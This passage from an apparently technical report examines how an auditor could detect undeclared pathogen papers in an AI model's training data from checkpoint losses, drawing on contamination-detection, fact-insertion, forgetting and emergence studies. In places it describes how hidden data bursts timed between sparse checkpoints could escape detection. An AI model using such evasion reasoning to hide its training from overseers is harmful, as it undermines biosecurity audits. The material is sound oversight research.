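It converts any score on the reference test into the score to expect on the suspect test. The method flags model $M$ when its actual score exceeds the expected one by more than a chosen margin $\delta$:

$$S_D(M) - H\left(S_{ref}(M)\right) > \delta$$

In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60 per cent on the reference test, so its expected score on the suspect test is 37 per cent. It actually scores 72 per cent, 35 points more than expected. To check whether such an excess could be luck, they repeat the calculation many times on random resamples of both the questions and the reference models.

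Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on models that they had contaminated themselves. They trained two small models on test questions or rewordings of them, with many different settings, and kept 61 of the resulting models. When the reference test consisted of new questions of the same kind, ConStat flagged 98.4 per cent of the 61. When it consisted of reworded questions, ConStat flagged 89.1 per cent of the 46 models that had trained on the original wording. The best rival methods reached 70.5 and 84.8 per cent, even though they had been tuned on clean questions that a real tester would not have. ConStat also estimated the size of the inflation well, with an $r^2$ of 0.94 against the true values. The one model it missed in the first test on GSM8K had gained only about 5 points. These percentages are detection rates, and a low rate of false alarms matters at least as much to an auditor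 who may accuse a developer.

Using a reference test of a different type probably produced some false alarms. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than predicted from its score on MathQA, another mathematics test. Phi-3-mini scored 16 points higher than predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the models' reasoning-focused training and small size caused these gaps. Models can write out their working on GSM8K but must choose an option immediately on MathQA, so training to reason in steps gives a model an advantage only on GSM8K.

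#### Applying ConStat to checkpoints

To carry this over, the auditor replaces the two test scores with two losses. The curve $H$ now converts a loss on control text into an expected loss on hazardous text, and the reference models are ones known to have had no pathogen papers. For checkpoint $i$, with control loss $C_i$ and hazardous loss $L_i$, the excess is

$$\hat\delta_i = H(C_i) - L_i$$

The unexplained gain is the change in this excess from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose the control loss falls from 2.10 to 2.08, and reference models with those control losses have hazardous losses of 2.45 and 2.43. The suspect model's hazardous loss falls from 2.44 to 2.37. Its excess rises from 0.01 to 0.06, so the unexplained gain is 0.05. The slope of $H$ serves the same purpose as $\beta$ but comes from other models. The auditor can therefore examine the size of the excess as well as its jumps,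 and a large excess at every checkpoint might reveal hidden data that the developer spread through the whole run.

The auditor would have to adapt the method by using a different subject as the reference. Dekoninck and colleagues count a model as contaminated only if its good performance does *not* carry over to similar questions. That definition suits people who want fair test scores, but a model that has really learned virology from hidden papers will also do well on reworded and new virology questions, so it would be clean by this definition. Using a different subject makes the pathogen audit more like the GSM8K and MathQA comparison than like the tests in which ConStat did best. A model whose developer put an unusual but permitted emphasis on biology could look like Phi-2.

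Suitable reference models are also scarce. Most open models were trained on web data that includes pathogen papers, so using them would set the expected hazardous loss too low and make hidden data harder to find. Dekoninck and colleagues make the same point about contaminated reference models, but accept the bias because it protects innocent models. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are better candidates, but they come from one group and are all the same size. Checkpoints from one run share the same data and design, so they can't be counted as separate models, and the resampling has to draw whole runs. With only three or four runs to draw from, the uncertainty in the expected loss will be large.

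### Training smaller models on the declared data

If the developer hands over the declared data itself, the auditor can train several models of increasing size on a sample of it, measure their losses on the hazardous and control texts, and extend the trend to the size of the developer's model. This method accounts for whatever the permitted documents teach about pathogens.

Training a small model on a random sample of the declared data takes relatively little compute. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. A model with 1 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is 0.01 per cent of what a model with 100 billion weights needs for 2 trillion tokens. But the small model sees only 1 per cent of the data, so if the declared data includes a thousand borderline papers, the sample will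 contain about ten of them.

The sample also has to keep the declared order. When Rathi and Radford switched on their medical filter 40 per cent of the way through training instead of at the start, it was about ten times less effective, measured by how much extra computation the filtered model needed to reach a given medical loss. A small model trained on the same documents in a different order may therefore give a poor forecast.

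Filter errors matter for the same reason. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their filter's labels, a small increase in errors greatly weakened an accurate filter, but further errors made little difference to one that was already bad. This is a problem if the developer has only described its filter and the auditor builds a substitute. If the substitute is slightly more accurate than the original, the small models trained with it will learn too little about pathogens. The expected hazardous loss will then be too high, and an honest developer's model will appear to have learned more about pathogens than its declared data would explain.

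### How the effect of filtering grows with model size

The auditor also has to know how the trend continues beyond the small models. In every study so far, filtering made more difference to larger models. Rathi and Radford measured the difference as a slowdown in compute, which reached about 30 times for document filtering in their largest model. If the unfiltered loss falls with compute $C$ as $C^{-\alpha}$, a slowdown of $S$ translates into a ratio of losses:

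$$\frac{L_{filtered}}{L_{unfiltered}} = S^{\alpha}$$

With an invented $\alpha$ of 0.05, a slowdown of 30 raises the loss by about 19 per cent, for instance from 2.00 to 2.37. The slowdown grew with size because the filtered models' loss on medical text fell more slowly as compute increased.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in proteins, over a wider range of sizes. They trained every model on about 315 billion tokens. The table gives the amount by which filtering raised the loss on viral proteins, first with only viral proteins removed and then with their close relatives removed as well (the second column adds two of their reported differences):

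| Weights | Viral proteins removed | Relatives removed too |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.161 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.259 |

On non-viral proteins, the difference stayed within 0.008 at every size. Maiwald and colleagues add that Roland and colleagues (2026) report the same trend in language models from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

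These numbers also show how well an auditor could have extrapolated from the first column for the three smallest models. A power law fits those models well, giving 0.021 at 35 million weights against the measured 0.019, but at 3 billion it predicts a gap of about 0.96, more than five times the measured 0.173. A straight line against the logarithm of size fits the small models badly, giving 0.040 at 35 million weights, yet it predicts 0.14 at 3 billion, which is close to the measured gap. Because the power law fits the small models better, the auditor would have had good reason to choose it over the line, even though its prediction at 3 billion is much less accurate.

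The average also hides large differences between viruses. At 650 million weights, removing all viral proteins raised the loss by 0.361 on proteins from human-infecting viruses that are not on biosecurity control lists, by 0.070 on listed pathogens other than influenza A, and by 0.008 on influenza A. At 3 billion weights, the retrovirus family accounted for about 77 per cent of the total increase. If text behaves similarly, an expected curve for "pathogens" may mostly describe a few well-studied ones, so the auditor should estimate a separate curve for each group of papers. For some groups, even a complete set of hidden papers might barely change the curve.

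### What an auditor can predict for much larger models

These studies support a prediction about the direction of the effect for a model with 300 billion weights, a hundred times the size of the largest protein model. Filtering should leave such a model further behind an unfiltered one on the excluded subject than it leaves smaller models. If a large model's developer says it removed the pathogen papers, but the model predicts them about as well as unfiltered models with the same control loss, there is more reason to doubt the declaration than there would be for a small model.

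The size of the gap is much less certain. Continuing the protein trend from 150 million weights to 300 billion would give a gap of about 0.33, but that estimate rests on three model sizes, each trained once, and on amino acids rather than text. Longer training would probably widen the gap, since it was still growing when Maiwald and colleagues stopped. Neither study closely matches a commercial text model that trains on trillions of tokens with a changing data mixture.

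The direction could even reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter misses, and they call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion weights. If large models do learn this way, an honestly filtered one will have a lower loss on hazardous text than extrapolation from small models predicts, and the auditor will see an unexplained gain even though no undeclared data was used. Question scores are even riskier to extrapolate, because some abilities appear only above a certain model size.

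For these reasons, small models are more useful for predicting the change in loss over one segment than for predicting the absolute loss of the finished model. If the declared mixture gains more cell biology at the fifteenth checkpoint, the auditor can make the same change in the small runs and see whether the hazardous loss falls faster than the control loss. Suppose it does, and the small models predict a fall of 0.04, compared with 0.022 from the control-text method. If the measured fall is 0.07, the unexplained gain is between 0.03 and 0.048, and the auditor should report both figures. Retraining the segment at full size would be a better way to settle the difference, if the auditor has enough compute.

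## What newly added documents do to the curve

Researchers have added known documents to training runs and measured the effect on the model's loss. The loss improved almost at once, but the gain faded unless the same facts kept appearing in the training data. The gain an auditor would see therefore depends heavily on when the developer saved its checkpoints.

### Inserting invented facts into a training run

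Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, ran the most detailed of these experiments. They needed facts that could not have been in any model's training data, so they had GPT-4 write 120 descriptions of things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed the training of OLMo, an open family of models with published checkpoints and training data. They used the 1 and 7 billion weight models, starting from checkpoints trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Each description took up at most one of the 2,048 sequences in a batch of about 4.2 million tokens.

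Forty of the descriptions appeared in the training data once. Another 40 appeared ten times word for word, 100 steps apart, and the last 40 appeared ten times at the same spacing, in a different paraphrase each time. Training then continued for 1,500 steps on ordinary data.

To measure what the model had learned, Chang and colleagues wrote 1,800 test sentences, 15 per description, and recorded the log-probability the model gave to the last few words of each. A third of the sentences repeated the exact wording of a description and a third reworded it. The rest required the model to combine facts from several sentences, such as naming the agreement that resulted from Mars's diplomacy with Jupiter's moons.

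The probability of the right words rose as soon as the model trained on a description and peaked within about 50 steps. The peak isn't immediate because the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, carries part of each adjustment over into the following steps. The probability then fell, but each further exposure added a new gain to what remained. Gains were largest on the exact wording, smaller on reworded sentences and smallest on combined facts. Verbatim repetition produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases on all three, but these gains faded faster. By 1,000 steps after the last insertions, the gains from the two methods were about equal.

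The 7-billion-weight model gained more from each exposure to a document than the smaller one. More prior training didn't help, even when Chang and colleagues gave all three checkpoints the same learning rate. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that later checkpoints acquire and retain new knowledge less well. So an auditor has no reason to expect hidden papers to cause a bigger jump late in a run just because the model has had more training by then.

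### How quickly the gain fades

Chang and colleagues express forgetting as the share of the peak gain that remains $t$ steps later. If $\ell$ is the log-probability of the right words, this share is

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_t - \ell_{before}}{\ell_{peak} - \ell_{before}}$$

They call the decline a power law, but the curve they fit is a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

$$R(t) \approx a \log_{10}\left(\frac{\tau}{t}\right)$$

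Here $a$ is the share of the peak gain that the model loses each time $t$ grows tenfold, and $\tau$ is the point at which nothing is left. These are the values for the 7-billion-weight model resumed at 500 billion tokens:

| Test sentence | Inserted text | Share lost per tenfold increase in steps | Gain vanishes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Verbatim repeats | 0.25 | 105 billion tokens |
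| Exact wording | Paraphrases | 0.21 | 234 billion |
| Reworded | Verbatim repeats | 0.25 | 95 billion |
| Reworded | Paraphrases | 0.23 | 87 billion |
| Combined facts | Verbatim repeats | 0.20 | 209 billion |
| Combined facts | Paraphrases | 0.15 | 759 billion |

Chang and colleagues list the vanishing points as logarithms of token counts without naming the base, but the base must be 10. The first row's value of 11.02 is then 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps. With natural logarithms it would be 61,000 tokens, a small fraction of one batch.

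All of these vanishing points are extrapolations. Chang and colleagues measured the decline for only 1,500 steps, so the first row extends the line about 17 times further than their data, and the 759 billion in the last row is little more than a guess.

A separate experiment suggests that the first row is roughly right. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from four public tests into OLMo-7B's training data, four times each. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average. After another 25,000 steps of ordinary training, 87 per cent of that rise had disappeared. The fitted line predicts that none of it would remain by then, so the real decline may have a longer tail, though the experiment measured accuracy rather than log-probability.

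They also found that the 7-billion-weight model needed 5.9 times as many tokens as the 1-billion-weight one to forget the same share, which matches the ratio of the models' exact sizes. If the number of tokens keeps growing in proportion to size, a model with 100 billion weights would take about 1.5 trillion tokens to lose 87 per cent of such a gain. Two models are weak evidence for this pattern, but a gain in a large model could plausibly last through several checkpoints.

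The vanishing point also depends on batch size. When Chang and colleagues used batches 16 times smaller, the vanishing point for the first row dropped from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, mostly because a smaller batch has fewer tokens per step. In steps, it dropped only from about 25,000 to 11,000, so an auditor who uses these figures should convert them to steps using the declared batch size.

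Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. If $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ the weight decay, the share of an adjustment made at step $t_1$ that directly survives at step $t_2$ is

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1 - \gamma_i\lambda)$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, half of the adjustment is left after about 23,000 steps. At all four settings that Bordt and colleagues tried, the model forgot faster than this. The auditor can therefore use the declared settings to estimate roughly how long a gain could last without new exposure. The estimate isn't a strict limit, because an early adjustment also influences later ones. When the learning rate approaches zero in an annealing phase, adjustments almost stop shrinking, so the effect of documents used in that phase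 has little time to fade.

### A burst between two checkpoints

Suppose the developer's twenty checkpoints cover a run of 2 trillion tokens with OLMo's batch size. Each segment is then 100 billion tokens, or about 24,000 steps, nearly as long as the gain in the first row takes to vanish. The developer trains on pathogen papers for a short stretch and goes back to the declared data. The formula gives the share of the peak gain that remains at the next checkpoint, using the values for verbatim repeats:

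| Steps between the peak and the next checkpoint | Exact wording | Combined facts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 14% |
| 20,000 | 2% | 8% |

If the papers lower the loss on specialist words by 0.40 at the peak, and the peak comes 10,000 steps before the checkpoint, the auditor using the exact-wording column will find a gain of 0.04 on those words. If specialist words make up 5 per cent of the text, the loss on whole papers will have fallen by just 0.002. If the peak comes 1,000 steps before the checkpoint, the gain on specialist words will be 0.14, but this too will have disappeared by the next checkpoint. The plot would show a sudden drop in loss and then an equal rise. An honest developer who temporarily changed the data mixture would produce the same shape.

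To catch at least a third of the gain from any burst, the auditor would need a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or nearly 480 of them for this run. Developers may not have kept that many. The early OLMo-1B checkpoints available to Chang and colleagues were 10,000 steps apart.

Missing a burst like this is less serious than it sounds, because the finished model will probably have lost most of the knowledge too. A developer who wants the finished model to retain knowledge of pathogens has to keep supplying the papers or add them near the end of training, and either should produce a gain at some checkpoint.

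### A steady supply of hidden papers

When the same facts come round every $T$ steps, the remainders add up. If every reading adds a gain $g$ that fades along the line above, the total settles at an average of

$$G = \frac{g\,a\,\tau}{T \ln 10}$$

With $a$ = 0.25, $\tau$ = 25,000 and a reading every 1,000 steps, the total gain is about 2.7 times the gain from one reading. This is a rough estimate, because Chang and colleagues measured $a$ after ten readings together and found that the first reading of a fact adds the most. If the new documents kept arriving from the fourteenth checkpoint onward, the auditor's plot would show the hazardous loss falling over the next segment or so, then running parallel to the expected curve but below it. Gains never build up for facts that return less often than every 25,000 steps. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why models do badly on rare facts.

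In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) measured how much text a model needs to retain facts during training. They trained an OLMo-2 model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, and used 10,000 paraphrases of each of four invented texts from Chang and colleagues' collection. Every 1,000 steps, a program tested the model on questions about the texts and raised or lowered the number of paraphrases in the next stretch of data. The program inserted between 0.1 and 0.8 million tokens per 1,000 steps, for a total of 26 million. At the end, the model answered 25 per cent of the questions correctly. The probability it assigned to the right answers had fluctuated a great deal during training.

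That comes to 6.5 million tokens per short text, while a thousand hidden papers of 10,000 tokens each contain only 10 million in total. The model would probably retain little of what appears in only one paper. It would retain the terms and facts that recur across papers, which helps the auditor because these are also the most likely to appear in the held-out papers.

General loss won't reveal documents added this way. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran nine other experiments in the same training run, altering 1.8 per cent of its data altogether. The final validation loss was still 2.6100, against 2.6088 for a matching model trained without any of the changes.

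The timing of the additions also matters. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions during different quarters of training. The model that received them only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, while the one that received them only in the last quarter had memorized more than a model trained on them throughout. Bordt and colleagues found that evenly spaced repeats left the strongest trace, but they scattered their questions at random and compared those whose repeats happened to fall earlier or later on average. Few of their "late" questions can therefore have been as concentrated as those in the last-quarter model.

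### When the gain comes late

Hidden documents don't always have an immediate effect. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, employer and four other facts. The models quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was. Their loss on these facts then stayed flat for a long time before they began to learn which facts belonged to which person. The flat stretch lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

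During this plateau, the models were learning to draw on the person's name when predicting a fact. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues imposed the attention patterns (which earlier words a model draws on, and how strongly) of a model that had passed the plateau on a new model, which then had no plateau. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, and some pathogens surely appear much more often than others in the scientific literature.

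A developer could therefore include hidden papers from the first step, and the hazardous loss might still fall suddenly much later, in a segment where the supply of papers hadn't changed. This is probably a problem mainly early in training. OLMo could already recall facts by 170 billion tokens, and Chang and colleagues saw immediate gains there, although the smaller model's results at that stage were erratic. But Zucchet and colleagues speculate that similar plateaus occur in ordinary training whenever a task requires a new mechanism of this kind.

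*LMEnt* (2025), which follows facts through pretraining, reports that how often a fact appears can't alone explain how models learn and forget it. Its models acquired the most facts in the last interval of training, when the learning rate was lowest, so an auditor should not assume that a small learning rate keeps new documents from having an effect.

### Gains on papers the model never read

The audit assumes that hidden papers improve predictions of other papers, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Wei and colleagues' models, inserting questions from three public tests just once was enough to raise accuracy on those questions. But on other questions from the same tests, the models did no better than models without insertions, apart from small gains on one test and in some versions of another. They did worse on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns.

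Bordt and Pawelczyk got a very different result with synthetic school mathematics. They replaced 0.09 per cent of the training data with 500,000 problems, and accuracy on *new* five-step problems rose from 5.8 to 51.5 per cent. The results probably differ because the mathematics problems all use the same few methods, whereas trivia questions have little in common. Pathogen papers are somewhere in between, because they share techniques and vocabulary but contain many findings that nobody could guess from another paper.

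New knowledge can even make predictions worse. As soon as Zucchet and colleagues' models learned facts about the people in their training biographies, they became confidently wrong about people who weren't in them, and confident errors raise the loss. Hidden papers on one virus might similarly worsen a model's predictions of specialist words in papers on another. The biographies are an extreme case, since no fact in them follows from any other, but they are another reason to plot each group of papers separately.

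Any improvement may also come from learning the style of the new documents. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented news articles, blog posts and other documents. One held-out test set had new documents about events from the training data, and another had documents about entirely different events. Training improved both the loss on held-out documents and the answers to questions, but some of the results suggested that the models had learned the general character of the fictional text rather than the individual facts. Control papers matched by journal help to rule out this explanation.

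Loss and question scores can also diverge when a developer repeats a small hidden collection many times. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that trained on the same documents for 100 passes. Its perplexity fell and then levelled off, but its recall of facts from the documents peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. An auditor with only the later checkpoints would see a large drop in loss but little improvement in answers.

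Even the question score can hide a change, because it is a net figure. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) separates the change in score into questions the model newly gets right and questions it newly gets wrong. Suppose a checkpoint newly gets 90 of 1,000 questions right and 80 wrong, so its score rises by one percentage point. If most of the 90 concern one family of viruses, that is much more informative than the one-point rise. Guesses also change between checkpoints, so the auditor should count the same changes on the control questions.

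### Invented facts and real pathogen papers

Invented facts are useful because researchers can be sure the model was never trained on them, but this also makes them a poor imitation of a technical field. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that Chang and colleagues' descriptions are full of futuristic subjects such as interstellar travel. OLMo's earlier training data would not have helped it predict what Zorgon did. Ordinary cell biology texts contain most of the words in a virology paper and some of the mechanisms, so a model already trained on them might learn the paper faster, or it might have less left to gain.

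Evidence suggests that prior exposure helps a model learn new facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* found that the best predictor of whether a model learned new facts about a place or person was how often that place or person had appeared in pretraining. The models learned almost nothing about the rare ones. If the same is true of facts about pathogens, a model whose developer really did filter its early data would learn little from the first hidden papers, and its jump would be smaller or later than Chang and colleagues' curves suggest.

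The amounts also differ. A hidden corpus might contain thousands of long papers that the model reads once each, whereas Chang and colleagues repeated short passages ten times within 1,000 steps. Their test sentences ended in a name or short phrase taken from the passages, a far more sensitive measure than the loss on a whole paper about something else. None of the models that received insertions during pretraining had more than 8 billion weights. An auditor can take the general shape of the curve from these experiments, but could better estimate the size of the jump by inserting real, harmless technical papers into a small copy of the declared run and measuring the result.

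## Sudden gains in training with no hidden data

A sudden drop in hazardous loss is good evidence of hidden documents only if honest training rarely produces one. Researchers have argued about sudden gains since 2022, mostly under the name "emergence", where a capability stays near chance and then rises sharply. Some of these gains come from how tests are scored, but others are real, and a few look much like the gains hidden documents would cause.

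### The dispute over emergence

Jason Wei and colleagues started the argument in 2022 with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, as *Emergence* (2025) recounts. On tasks that need such an ability, models score at chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. Many readers took this as evidence that nobody could forecast a large model's abilities from small ones, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). If abilities were this unpredictable on every measure, and during training as well as across model sizes, an auditor couldn't draw an expected curve.

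In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Their argument, which *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes, is that an all-or-nothing score can leap while the probability behind it rises smoothly. Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and the model gives each correct token the same probability $p$. It then produces the whole answer with probability $p^{10}$:

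| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

When the probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the test score more than triples, but the loss falls by only 0.12, slightly less than it fell between 0.7 and 0.8. An auditor who plotted the score would see a sudden jump even though the loss fell steadily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends using a continuous score where possible, separating easy questions from hard ones and varying the prompts before calling anything emergent.

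Schaeffer and colleagues found that 8 per cent of the tasks with the sharpest breakthroughs in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, stayed emergent even under continuous scores, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Du and colleagues (2024) then related abilities to pretraining loss instead of model size. On certain tasks, an ability appeared only once the loss had fallen below a threshold, and they concluded that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). This matters more to an auditor than the original claim about model size, because loss falls throughout a training run, so a single model could pass such a threshold between two checkpoints.

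By late 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others. Researchers have seen sharp transitions within single training runs in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* also describes DataDecide, a study of 25 training corpora in which continuous metrics made results on five well-known benchmarks over 80 per cent predictable from runs with 0.01 per cent of the compute. These findings are compatible, because broad benchmarks average over many skills while the sharp transitions tend to show up on narrow tasks. Pathogen biology is a narrow subject, which makes a sudden gain there harder for an auditor to interpret.

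### A threshold in the data mixture

Most of the emergence debate is about skills such as arithmetic. The closest match to hidden pathogen papers is an experiment on learning facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) wrote five-sentence biographies of invented people, giving each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed the biographies with ordinary web text and trained models of the Pythia design, from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. Each time a biography came up in training, a program shuffled its sentences and picked new templates for them. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the fact exactly.

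The mixing ratio $r$ is the share of biographies in the training data. Models with 410 million weights learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies when $r$ was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, but reached about 80 per cent accuracy at 0.4. At 0.3, the model got 0.45 per cent of the facts right, compared with 0.44 per cent for guessing, even though it had been through all the biographies roughly 75 times.

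Gu and colleagues tried no ratio between 0.3 and 0.4 at this size, so the rise may be less abrupt than it looks. They used finer steps for models with 70 million weights and repeated those runs with three random seeds. Mean accuracy there rose steeply but not in a single jump, from 0.8 per cent at a ratio of 0.25 to 7.3 per cent at 0.30, 27.5 per cent at 0.35 and 58.1 per cent at 0.45.

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With $r$ at 0.2, the 410-million-weight model's accuracy stayed near zero even after four times as much training, or about 200 passes through each biography. A 70-million-weight model's accuracy was also near zero after about 3,000 passes. When Gu and colleagues fixed the mixture and varied the model's size, accuracy again stayed near zero and then climbed quickly to above 60 per cent. The scoring can't fully explain these transitions, because they saw the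 same ones in validation loss.

With $r$ fixed at 0.2, using fewer biographies means that each one appears more often in training. A 410-million-weight model trained on 800,000 of the biographies scored 1.2 per cent, and one trained on 720,000 scored 39.8 per cent. So a developer could produce a jump by removing documents from a collection, as long as the collection kept its share of the training data.

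#### Why a model might learn all the facts at once

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing the model to a knapsack with limited room. Suppose a model can store $M$ bits of information, and its loss on web text falls with capacity as $C + AM^{-\alpha}$. One more bit spent on web text lowers the total loss by

$$(1-r)\,\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$$

while one more bit spent on biographies lowers it by $rp$, where $p$ is how often each fact comes up within the biographies. The best possible model puts each bit where it lowers the loss most. A small model has so much left to learn about web text that it should spend all its capacity there. As $M$ grows, web text offers less and less per bit, until the biographies become the better use. Every biography is equally common, so they all become worth learning at the same point.

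Setting the two values equal gives the frequency that a fact needs in the whole training mixture before a model will learn it. When $r$ is small, this is

$$f_{thres} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

To check this, Gu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on biographies with widely varying frequencies and recorded how common a biography had to be for the model to learn it. The threshold fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152, close to the 1.283 they had predicted from the loss on web text. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger learns facts that are about 14 times rarer. They also found that larger models in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families had learned facts about less popular Wikipedia subjects, though the slope varied between families.

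The power law is one reason to share Rathi and Radford's concern that a large model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter misses. If the law holds at these sizes, a model with 1 billion weights needs a fact to appear about 200 times as often as a model with 100 billion does. Small models trained on the declared data could therefore miss leaked facts that the large model learns. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's performance on a small domain may be a poor predictor of a larger model's.

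### Crossing the threshold during one run

Gu and colleagues mostly compared separate runs, each with a fixed data mixture. The checkpoints in an audit come from a single model of fixed size, so a transition between them would need a different trigger, most obviously a change in the mixture, such as at the start of an annealing phase.

The threshold does seem to apply to a partly trained model. Gu and colleagues took a 1-billion-weight Pythia model at training step 100,000 and continued training it on a mixture containing 20 per cent biographies. With 2.56 million biographies, its accuracy was still no better than guessing after another 64 billion tokens. With half as many biographies at the same ratio, accuracy reached 33 per cent.

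Suppose an audited developer's filter missed some virology papers, and a typical fact from them appears once every 20 million tokens. The model can learn the fact only if it appears at least once every 10 million. At the fifteenth checkpoint the developer triples the share of scientific text, as declared. The fact now appears about once every 7 million tokens, and the model starts to learn it and many others like it. Facts in ordinary microbiology were already common enough to learn, so the control loss falls only a little. The auditor finds a large unexplained drop in the hazardous loss, even though every document is in the declared dataset.

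Small additions can also matter. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues rewrote the key facts from real Wikipedia biographies as short entries with a name, birth date and occupation. Adding entries that amounted to 10 per cent of the original text let the model learn about four times as many facts, and 30 per cent let it learn about twenty times as many. The biographies' total share of the mixture stayed the same.

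Still, a jump of this kind in a real audit would probably be smaller and more gradual. Real facts vary in frequency and difficulty, so they would cross their thresholds at different times. Gu and colleagues expect this to blur the transition. Their main runs also repeated the biographies dozens of times, and their theory describes a model that has trained long enough to use its capacity as well as possible. An annealing phase may be too short for that.

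Accuracy can also rise late in training when the data mixture is fixed. As Gu and colleagues lowered the mixing ratio towards the threshold, the number of steps a model needed to reach a given accuracy grew faster than exponentially. A model trained just above the threshold might therefore show no progress for most of a run, like the plateaus Zucchet and colleagues found in fact learning.

### Sudden drops when the mixture stays the same

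Some drops in loss come from a new mechanism forming inside the model. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) documents one in BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words. In all three training runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads (components that select which other words to draw on) began to focus on grammatically related words. Soon afterwards, the model began to do much better on grammar tests.

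Chen and colleagues also tested whether the attention heads were responsible for the later improvement on complex grammar. When they added a penalty that discouraged heads from linking grammatically related words, the improvement did not occur. The transitions were visible in continuous metrics as well as in test scores.

This drop happened after about 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens, going by their batch size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which several other basic mechanisms formed between 2 and 10 billion tokens in Pythia models, regardless of size. This timing is reassuring because in a run of 2 trillion tokens with twenty checkpoints, all of these would form before the first checkpoint.

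But narrower abilities can appear later. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence of digits, in Pythia models with up to 410 million weights, using ten training runs per size. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, often only 1,000 steps apart. The jump came at a different point in each run, and in some of the smaller models it never happened. Larger models jumped earlier on average.

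The jump came from the model learning which tokens to attend to. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, it recovered most of the improvement. They tested single prompts and elementary tasks, so it is unclear whether larger models pick up more advanced abilities this abruptly.

The total loss shows little sign of such events because it averages over many of them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, show that many sharp drops at different times can add up to a smooth curve. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, they grouped examples by how the loss changed during training. The groups corresponded to digit positions, and when they also separated the changes by direction in weight space, they found the skill of carrying a digit. For an auditor,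 this is a drawback of scoring only specialist words on one subject. A narrower measurement makes hidden papers easier to detect, but it also makes the curve less smooth even when all the training data has been declared.

#### Abilities that come and go

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger swings late in training. One test gives the model a series of sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the pattern. The model can either do the arithmetic or continue the sequence. OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. The training data was randomly shuffled throughout, and the mixture did not change.

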